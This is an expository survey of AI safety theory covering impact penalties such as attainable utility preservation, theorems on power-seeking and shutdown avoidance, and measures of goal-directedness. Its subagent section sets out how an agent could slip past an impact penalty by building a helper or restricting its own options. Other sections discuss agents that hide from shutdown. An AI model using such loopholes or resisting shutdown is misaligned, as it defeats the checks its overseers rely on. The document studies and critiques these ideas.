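Suppose a room holds a hundred intact vases, the robot can break any of them but repair none, and γ is 1, so that only whether a state can be reached matters. The robot can initially reach every pattern of broken and intact vases. Breaking one vase rules out the half of the patterns in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. It is 0.75 for two broken vases, about 0.999 for ten, and just under 1 for all hundred. The penalty now rises with the damage, as Krakovna and colleagues wanted. But the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is still less than twice the penalty for breaking one, and once ten are broken, breaking another adds almost nothing.

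An agent can still cause side effects if the reward outweighs the penalty. For example, it has to break eggs to make an omelette, and it will break them if the reward for the omelette is large enough. Walking around a vase takes only a few seconds, so the penalty is enough to keep the agent from breaking it.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability gives every state the same importance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, in addition to the main reward R. The attainable utility Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then did its best to maximise Rᵢ. The penalty compares each action with a "no-op", which means doing nothing for one step:

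Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent maximises R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) is the sum of the attainable utilities after a no-op, and λ sets how strict the penalty is.

For example, one auxiliary reward might be for displaying the vase and another for painting the walls. If the robot does nothing, its attainable utilities are 10 and 6. If it walks through the vase, they are 0 and 6, for a penalty of 10. If it walks around the vase, it loses a little painting time, so they are 10 and 5.9, for a penalty of 0.1. With a scale of 16 and λ at 0.67, breaking the vase reduces the reward by about 0.42 and the detour reduces it by about 0.004.

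The designers don't need to include the correct goal among the auxiliary rewards. AUP assumes that different goals depend on many of the same things. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, every product that needs the machine becomes harder to make. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a varied set of goals will therefore probably still be able to pursue the correct one once the designers have worked out what it is.

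AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses. If people want to switch an agent off, it will lose its ability to pursue nearly every goal if it does nothing, but it can keep that ability by hiding from them. A penalty only for losses would not discourage hiding. The absolute value in AUP's formula also penalises the ability gained relative to doing nothing, which gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown. Nayebi later used a version of AUP as the low-impact component of his ranked scheme for corrigibility.

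### The choice of baseline

Both measures depend on the baseline they compare the agent's effects with. Each of the obvious baselines creates a bad incentive in at least one simple case.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent started | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks |
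| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent puts a vase on the belt, because the vase breaks only later |

In the sushi case, the agent tries to prevent any irreversible change, even one it didn't cause. In the vase case, the vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. Turner and his colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to avoid both problems. To catch delayed effects, they had the agent simulate several steps of doing nothing, once after the action and once after the no-op, and compare the results. These simulations are called inaction rollouts.

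Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each testing for a different side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The auxiliary rewards were 30 random functions. AUP with rollouts got the best possible result in all five gridworlds, relative reachability in three, and a learning agent with no penalty in two. In further tests, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour. A version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the off switch.

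The 2019 results support the choice of baseline and the absolute value more than they support attainable utility itself, because Turner and his colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the same baseline and also penalised gains. Their theorem shows only that the learning algorithm settles on stable values. The evidence that the penalty fits the intended concept of impact came from the five tests, which covered cases people had thought of in advance.

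Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so the stepwise baseline does not penalize the agent for spilling coffee over the seats. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

### The subagent loophole

The AUP penalty depends only on what the agent itself could attain. Stuart Armstrong explains in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* how an agent could get around the penalty by building a helper, or subagent.

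Suppose a robot's task is to press a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button, and the attainable utility for that reward is 10. The penalty uses the stepwise baseline without rollouts.

1. The robot assembles a second robot from parts beside it. It stays as close to the red button as it would have been if it had done nothing, so the penalty is |10 − 10| = 0.
2. It programs the helper to wait for two turns and then do anything that serves the first robot's goal.
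3. It switches the helper on. If the first robot now headed for the red button, the waiting helper couldn't get in its way, so the attainable utility is still 10 and the penalty is still 0.
4. From then on, the first robot does nothing. The formula compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so the penalty stays at 0 whatever the helper does.

Rollouts close only part of the loophole. If they assume that the robot follows some policy other than its real one, the helper can watch the robot and behave well only while the robot follows that policy. If they assume inaction, the helper can't tell the simulation from reality, because the robot really does nothing. The helper must then keep the robot's attainable utility roughly unchanged, but it can still gain abilities that the robot isn't allowed to have. For example, the helper can stand right next to the red button, because the robot itself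 is no closer, but it can't press the button. The penalty was meant to stop the robot from gaining this kind of power, but it now only stops the helper from using it.

Counting the helper's abilities as the robot's own could repair the formula, but this requires a definition of a helper. Armstrong points out that the robot could set a boulder rolling towards the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could attain if it chose to roll elsewhere. Hudson's corrigibility transformation has a similar gap, since it takes as given which actions create new agents.

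The robot can also reduce the penalty without a helper. Under the inaction baseline, it is normally penalized if its route brings it within easy reach of the red button. If it first disables its own steering, it can pass the button without gaining the ability to turn towards it. In general, the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions.

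The loophole doesn't affect the results from the five gridworlds, because the gridworlds contained no parts for building a robot. It matters for agents with many more options, and those agents most need a reliable penalty. Anyone can check Armstrong's example step by step without first agreeing on a theory of impact. Repairing the definition is harder, because it requires deciding which of the things an agent sets in motion count as part of the agent.

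### Whether a measure can ignore human values

A broader objection is that no impact measure can be both safe and useful if it ignores human values. Curing a deadly disease and spreading one both change how attainable many goals are, so a measure that ignores values may give them similar scores. A penalty strong enough to prevent the epidemic would then also prevent the cure. Krakovna and her colleagues acknowledged that penalising gains as well as losses can hinder desirable changes. They also suggested giving states different weights, which a system could learn from human feedback, and this would bring human values back into the measure.

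*Conservative Agency* contains several replies. The main reward still specifies which changes to make, so the penalty only has to discourage large changes. Designers can also start with a very strict penalty and relax it until the agent becomes useful. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every attainable utility to zero, so the penalty equals the scale. The agent therefore receives 1 − λ for finishing and never finishes if λ is above 1. Designers can also choose auxiliary goals related to the task. An agent that has learned to handle vases, clean floors and operate machines would incur a penalty for anything that interferes with those activities.

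Lowering λ gradually is safe only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. This held in most of the gridworlds but may not hold for a very capable agent. Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that AUP lacks a principled way to choose λ, requires computing the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, and offers no guarantee about how often harm occurs. The suggestion to choose relevant goals partly concedes the objection, because people have to decide which goals are relevant.

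Overman and Bayati keep the form of the penalty but replace the attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can include weaker AI models. The overseers judge what matters, and the formula only combines their scores.

Turner himself came to doubt the approach. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said it doesn't address problems such as inner alignment (whether a trained system adopts the goal its designers intended). He also said maximising an objective seemed the wrong framework for producing the properties people want from a very powerful AI.

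### From attainable utility to POWER

AUP treats a gain in the ability to pursue many goals as a kind of impact. The average of that ability over many goals is a natural measure of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, V(s) is the highest total discounted reward any policy can obtain under R starting from s, and E is the average over the draws. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average reward per step. POWER measures how well an agent could do across many possible goals, while Harms's measure of the same name is about whether the world responds to a person's wishes.

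Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, where the agent stays forever. The right branch leads to a room where it can choose between two end states, A and B. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

In the left end state, the agent gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. In the room, it picks the higher of two rewards. The probability that both are below x is x², so the higher one has density 2x, and its average is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. POWER is therefore 1/2 in the left end state and 2/3 in the room.

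A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Each of the three end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them are on the right, so two thirds of reward functions favour going right. An agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to go left or right, because the left end state and the room are equally likely to have the higher reward.

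If the left end state represents being switched off, this is a small mathematical model of the instrumental convergence thesis, an old argument that AI agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. If the right branch led to ten end states instead of two, a patient agent would choose shutdown under only one reward function in eleven.

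### The 2021 theorem

The fractions in the example depend on drawing the rewards independently and evenly. If only the left end state ever had a positive reward, every agent would go left. The version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS avoids this assumption by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements, in which the same rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, are assigned to different states.

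| Left end state | A | B | Best branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The proof matches each rearrangement that makes the left branch best with one that makes the right branch best, by swapping the rewards of the left end state and A. Different rearrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour right as favour left.

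The general theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping some states turns every outcome in the smaller set into one in the larger set. Suppose also that neither set shares any states with the remaining outcomes that could be best for some reward function. Then, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states make an outcome in the larger set optimal as make one in the smaller set optimal. Such agents therefore tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. Many models represent shutdown as a single state of this kind, so for most rearrangements the best policy avoids it.

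In 2019 Turner claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that he had misinterpreted one of his results, and he corrected the claim. The final paper includes an environment where gaining POWER is a detour under most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues note that their theorem applies to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, but most real tasks are only partly observable and trained systems are rarely optimal. They also note that designers don't choose reward functions at random. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

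The name POWER also influences how people interpret the result. One reader of Turner's blog post observed that the same mathematics could have been titled "optimal agents avoid irreversible changes", which would have reassured many of the people it alarmed. The paper suggests that optimal agents tend not to break a vase immediately, because that would reduce their options. Turner replied that the agents in his models eventually use up their options, since they have to settle on some outcome. The reader answered that if exactly one branch were reversible, it would probably be the most popular choice across utility functions, though not necessarily a majority choice. Neither disputed the theorem, but they disagreed about which intended concept it described.

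### Turner's reassessment

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the post that introduced the work. He called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" and said he expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who didn't already understand what was wrong with it.

Turner's main complaint was that the theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal, so that an agent trained on a reward tries to get as much of it as possible. He now thinks this misdescribes reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. The reward determines how the training algorithm adjusts the network, so it strengthens some of the computations that led to the rewarded behaviour. The resulting system might pursue something that merely went along with reward in training, or follow habits and rules without pursuing any particular outcome.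 Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals that trained systems might have.

Turner also changed his mind about optimal policies. Another researcher had told him years earlier that the best possible policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computing power, so it had little to do with how real agents behave. The researcher also considered AIXI a misleading model of intelligence because it is just brute-force search. Turner had answered that physicists learn a lot from spherical cows, and that it is best to understand the simple case first. He later wrote that the researcher had been right and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful.

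A proof assistant could have checked every line of the theorem without revealing either problem, because both are about whether "policy that is optimal for a reward function" fits the intended concept of a capable AI system with a goal. Turner found the mismatch by thinking about how training works, and the critic had seen part of it before the proof was final.

### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the earlier assumption that agents are optimal. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if rearranging the setting can always turn a choice of A into a choice of B. If there are n ways of doing this, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then among the rearrangements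 of any setting, at least n times as many lead to B as to A.

In the paper's example, Pac-Man can either die to a ghost or survive and get a cherry or an apple. If dying has the highest utility, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes Pac-Man survive. There are two such swaps, so at least twice as many rearrangements of the utilities lead to survival as to death. This is the factor of two in the table of rewards, whereas the 2021 theorem guaranteed only "at least as many".

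Retargetability is a much weaker condition than optimality. It holds for many decision rules based on the expected utility of outcomes, including some that choose badly. It fails for a procedure that runs into the ghost whatever its setting.

Retargetability can also fail because an algorithm isn't capable enough. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't make it leave. Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, can probably be retargeted to other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward function. They add that the results may not apply, or may not be worrying, if the AI is aligned with human interests, if its decisions aren't retargetable,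 or if they are retargetable only between immediate actions.

The definition is so broad that it includes procedures with no goals. One of the paper's examples is a procedure with a setting from 1 to 6, which sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the setting is 1 and to the fruit otherwise. Pac-Man survives under five of the six settings, so this procedure "tends to seek power" in the same sense as a skilled planner. The theorem is true of both because it only counts settings. To predict what a trained system will do, one also has to know how likely training is to produce each setting.

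### What the count can show

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the count itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network, and it does nothing there except count sheep. In the example with three end states, shutdown is best for a third of reward functions. If ten Dreamland states replace shutdown, and the agent can stay in any of them, a patient agent prefers one of them under ten out of twelve reward functions. The theorem then implies that most agents will choose to enter Dreamland and stay there.

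One could reply that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly identical and value them about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but it means we can no longer infer much about the agent's choice from the number of states. The original argument also relied on counting states, since it represented shutdown as one state and everything else as many. Impact measures that count changes have the same weakness, because the result depends on how someone chose to divide up the world.

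Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's goals reveals little about its behaviour, because the agent acts on the values it has. Counting rearrangements would matter if slightly different training could easily have given the agent any of the rearranged goals, but someone would have to show this. And even if most agents avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that they would disempower humanity to do so. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

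Defenders can accept much of this and still find the theorems useful. Turner compared the situation to learning that typing random strings usually makes a computer explode. A careful person who learned this would stop typing altogether until they understood the cause. On this view, the theorem puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build a powerful agent whose goals they can't inspect. Turner also still thinks the results are informative about goals that a system represents internally and uses for planning, if it has any.

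In a review of the original post, John Wentworth, who proposed the idea of "true names", called POWER a basically correct notion of power. He criticised the model for treating each state of the world as a single unit with no internal structure. In a strategy game, players can build and destroy many different things, but over a long period the outcome depends mainly on a few resources, so players with very different aims compete for them. If the real world has this structure, instrumental convergence follows from how things affect each other at a distance and doesn't depend on how a modeller counts states. This would answer the Dreamland objection, but Wentworth only sketched the idea and did not prove a theorem.

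*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that the claim may not help much in predicting what agents will do. Better predictions would require knowing which goals training tends to produce and what it means for a trained system to have a goal.

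## Goal-directedness: when does a system have a goal?

The oldest formal answer is that a system has a goal if it acts as if it were maximising a utility function. Economists have described people this way since the 1940s, and Turner's theorems about power do the same for AI agents.

### Why every system maximises something

Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will pay for one taxi after another and end up where they started. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses this example, from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, to explain a family of mathematical results showing, roughly, that an agent that can't be described as having consistent preferences must be following a strategy that does worse than another available one. A related theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose preferences between gambles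 meet four conditions acts as if it maximised the average of some utility function.

Some alignment researchers concluded that a very capable AI would look like a utility maximiser, because it would not waste resources in obvious ways. They expected it to pursue its goal relentlessly, acquiring resources and resisting interference.

In 2018 Rohin Shah pointed out a gap in this argument. For any system, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to the history the system produces and 0 to every other history. The system maximises this function perfectly. If chance affects the history, the function can give 1 to every history in which the system follows its policy throughout. A robot whose motors twitch according to a fixed list of random numbers is therefore a perfect maximiser, although it isn't trying to do anything. The taxi passenger is also a perfect maximiser, because a utility function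 over whole histories can give the highest value to going round in circles.

"Maximises some utility function" is therefore a trivial definition of having a goal, as Pareto optimality was a trivial definition of acting well. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the point and concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to the premises that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every behaviour is goal-directed. The comment calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

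Shah's conclusion is narrow. He thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, but this prediction about people doesn't follow from a theorem about preferences.

### Restricting the utility functions

The construction works only because the utility function can depend on every detail of a history. *A simple toy coherence theorem* removes this freedom by considering an agent that cares only about the final state, in a world without chance. Suppose a robot can end up only in the kitchen or the study, and can reach either room in the last step from both the hall and the garage. Its policy is to go to the kitchen from the hall and to the study from the garage. The choice in the garage is a mistake if the kitchen is worth more, and the choice in the hall is a mistake if the study is worth more. The policy is therefore optimal only if both rooms are worth the same, in which case every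 policy is optimal. If we exclude that case, some policies maximise none of the remaining utility functions, so the definition again rules some policies out.

This restriction also excludes ordinary goals. A writer may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Records can be lost or forged, so no single state of the world shows whether she succeeded, and her goal therefore concerns a whole history. A reader commenting on *a simple toy coherence theorem* accepts the mathematics but asks why anyone should expect a superintelligence to come from the restricted set.

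Training may give us a reason to expect that AI systems won't go round in circles. Developers reward systems for results, and one that did this would score badly, so training would remove the behaviour. This is a good argument, but it depends on facts about training, not on the coherence theorems.

Another proposal ignores differences between histories that no realistic designer or optimising process would care about. Nobody cares which random sequence of twitches a robot makes, so no permitted utility function could single out that sequence. The twitching robot therefore doesn't count as goal-directed, but someone has to decide which differences matter, as with impact measures that count changes.

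Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. One critic replied that better reasons to expect coherence would not be enough to establish goal-directedness, because the twitching robot is already coherent. The argument lacks an account of goals that excludes the robot.

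### The intentional stance

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. We can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett called the third approach the intentional stance. Predicting a chess program's next move from the currents in its circuits would be hopeless, but assuming that it wants to win often gives a good guess.

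*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

1. Choose the decisions to predict and a utility function U.
2. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. For a single decision, such a policy takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | a]). It chooses at random if β is 0 and always takes the best action if β is infinite.
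3. Find the value of β that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the system's actions, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

If q(a) is the model's probability for action a and there are n possible actions, the score for one decision is

MEG = max over β of E[ln q(a) − ln(1/n)]

In the paper's running example, a mouse can move left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The mouse knows which side and moves towards the cheese with probability p. The best model also predicts a move towards the cheese with probability p, so

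MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

The score is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.37 nats at p = 0.9, and about 0.69 nats, or one bit, at p = 1. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. The score measures evidence, which adds up over independent choices. After ten such choices by the mouse with p = 0.9, the total is about 3.7 nats, so its behaviour is typically about forty times as probable if it is seeking cheese as if it is moving at random.

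MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG meets three conditions that a measure of goal-directedness should meet. First, doubling every utility or adding a constant does not change the score. Second, the score is 0 for random behaviour and reaches its maximum when the system always takes the single best action. Third, a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. Earlier methods failed the first condition. When MacDermott and colleagues applied one of them to a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the method predicted the mouse's behaviour better after the utilities were doubled, although the goal was the same.

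If nobody knows which goal a system might have, MEG can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they added goal squares, the score for the official reward fell because reaching the goal by accident became easier. The highest score over the class stayed high because the agent still headed for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those.

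### What MEG counts as a goal

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a version of the score that is negative for systems that do worse than chance. The repair is easy because the original score measures only how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

The choice of variables is a harder problem. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so the trivial construction returns. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on other things, such as where the mouse ends up. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. If the chosen variables leave out the one that the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly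 low. MEG therefore measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

The score also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step and then spend their time in different places. Computing the score requires running various policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

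A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm gets the maximum MEG score, 0.69 nats per decision, for keeping the room comfortable. Someone who agrees with Dennett can accept this result, but someone who thinks having a goal requires planning will call the thermostat a counterexample. Because people disagree about the thermostat, it can't settle whether MEG fits the intended concept.

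### Ability and effort

A system may miss its target because it doesn't try or because it isn't able to hit it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the same capabilities − random result)

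All three results are averages. In the table, reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. A system scores 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities, however poor they are, and 0 if it does no better than chance. The same mice score very differently on the two measures.

| Mouse | Moves towards the cheese | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sense of smell, moves at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
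| Good sense of smell, makes little effort | 60% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Poor sense of smell, does its best | 60% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Good sense of smell, always seeks the cheese | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Good sense of smell, always avoids the cheese | 0% | 0.69 | −1 |

Both formulas are exact and mathematically correct. MEG is suited to finding out whether a goal explains what a system does, and GD to finding out how hard the system is trying. The everyday concept of having a goal includes some of each idea.

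To calculate GD for language models, Everitt and colleagues needed to know what each model could do. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks with three to five virtual blocks. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the height. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random changes to its actions and irrelevant text from Wikipedia making the task harder.

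The researchers tested the skills separately. For the high tower, they asked each model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They took the average height of these simulated towers as the best they could expect from that model. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers averaged 17 and the model's towers averaged 16.5, the model's GD would be 0.75.

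Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but did not. GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its skills allowed.

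The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that GD measures a stable trait. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Under this definition, part of the difficulty becomes defining "capabilities". Everitt and colleagues infer them from short tasks, assuming that a model tries harder on these than on long ones. A model that made equally little effort on both would look incapable and could score 1. They also measure only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. If developers have trained a model to keep its answers short, skipping measurements may serve that goal well but would count as a lack of goal-directedness under GD.

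### Looking inside the system

An agent with a mistaken map may take a wrong turn while trying to reach its destination, and we have to know what it believes to distinguish this from aimlessness. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify an agent's beliefs by examining the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI language model, as it moved through grids towards a goal square.

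Arghal and colleagues first tested the model's behaviour on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide, some empty and others mazes. The share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on empty grids to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys are worth having in games.

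The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two steps of its true position. Its output gave an approximate map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map.

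That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because on a grid with few walls, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal. Even a map with the goal in the wrong place would make many mistakes look sensible. Among the grids where the model made mistakes, the match was closest, at 88%, on those with the fewest walls. Overall, the real grid explained the model's moves slightly better than the map did. The map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

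Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about its plans, but there is only weak evidence that the model uses it. Directly altering this activity changed the model's choices only when done in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

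### Whether there is a fact to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. According to the paper, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and several descriptions of the system's goals may be equally good. If this is right, the problem extends to deception, because many definitions of deception require an intention to mislead.

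Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to MEG are weak. For example, they imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where every path is an equally good way of seeking cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, the same as for random behaviour. They acknowledge this, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. A score of 0 nats means that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal, which seems the right answer when there is no cheese.

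The objection about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it may want to keep the cheese from another mouse. Any of these goals would lead to the same run. Adding one more condition to a goal always gives a slightly different goal, and a researcher who didn't think to include that condition can't use any formula to distinguish the two.

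They also object that MEG treats the agent's surroundings as a mechanism, although real agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff. To interpret the move, we have to know what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But they tested only two kinds of classifier on one kind of network, and they grant that the classifiers may be at fault. Arghal and colleagues later read part of a language model's plan from its activity while it worked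 on a task, which counts against the general conclusion.

The best reply to the whole argument is that a measurement can depend on a choice and still be objective. A passenger's speed is 0 relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but anyone who chooses the same reference point gets the same answer. Similarly, everyone who applies MEG to the same behaviour with the same variables and utility functions gets the same score. MacDermott and colleagues had already described the score as relative to a set of variables. Granularity also matters less if researchers can run experiments. If they replace the cheese with bread, a mouse that wants food will still run to it, but one that wants cheese will not.

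The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one reference point to another, but researchers have no general rule for converting MEG scores between sets of variables. MacDermott and colleagues did prove that if an agent can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. Experiments are also limited in AI safety, because the situation that would distinguish a harmless goal from a dangerous one may be too risky to create.

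Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They recommend simulating many agents together and observing features such as persistence, without first defining goals. But researchers would still need a definition of persistence to tell an agent that keeps trying from one stuck in a loop. Everitt and colleagues had this problem when they counted how often a model repeated a measurement, because weaker models sometimes got stuck producing the same output.

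### A narrow definition and a strong theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) chose a much narrower definition in *General agents contain world models* and proved much more from it. They asked whether an agent needs a world model to achieve many different goals. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state.

The definition assumes a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. A simple goal is to bring about one of a set of states or actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in sequence, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. An agent that acts on the goals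 it is given meets the definition if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The theorem states that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities of its world. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice. Suppose a robot sweeps a floor that keeps getting dirty, and sweeping works 80% of the time. We ask the robot to sweep 100 times and let it choose between two targets, at most k successes or more than k. A competent robot chooses the higher target when k is 50 and the lower one when k is 95. It switches when k is around 80, so we can infer the success rate from its choices even if it never states it.

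For this transition, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 gives an estimate within 0.06 of the true probability. The theorem also covers agents that are far from optimal. If n is 10,001, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives an estimate within 0.02. The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities.

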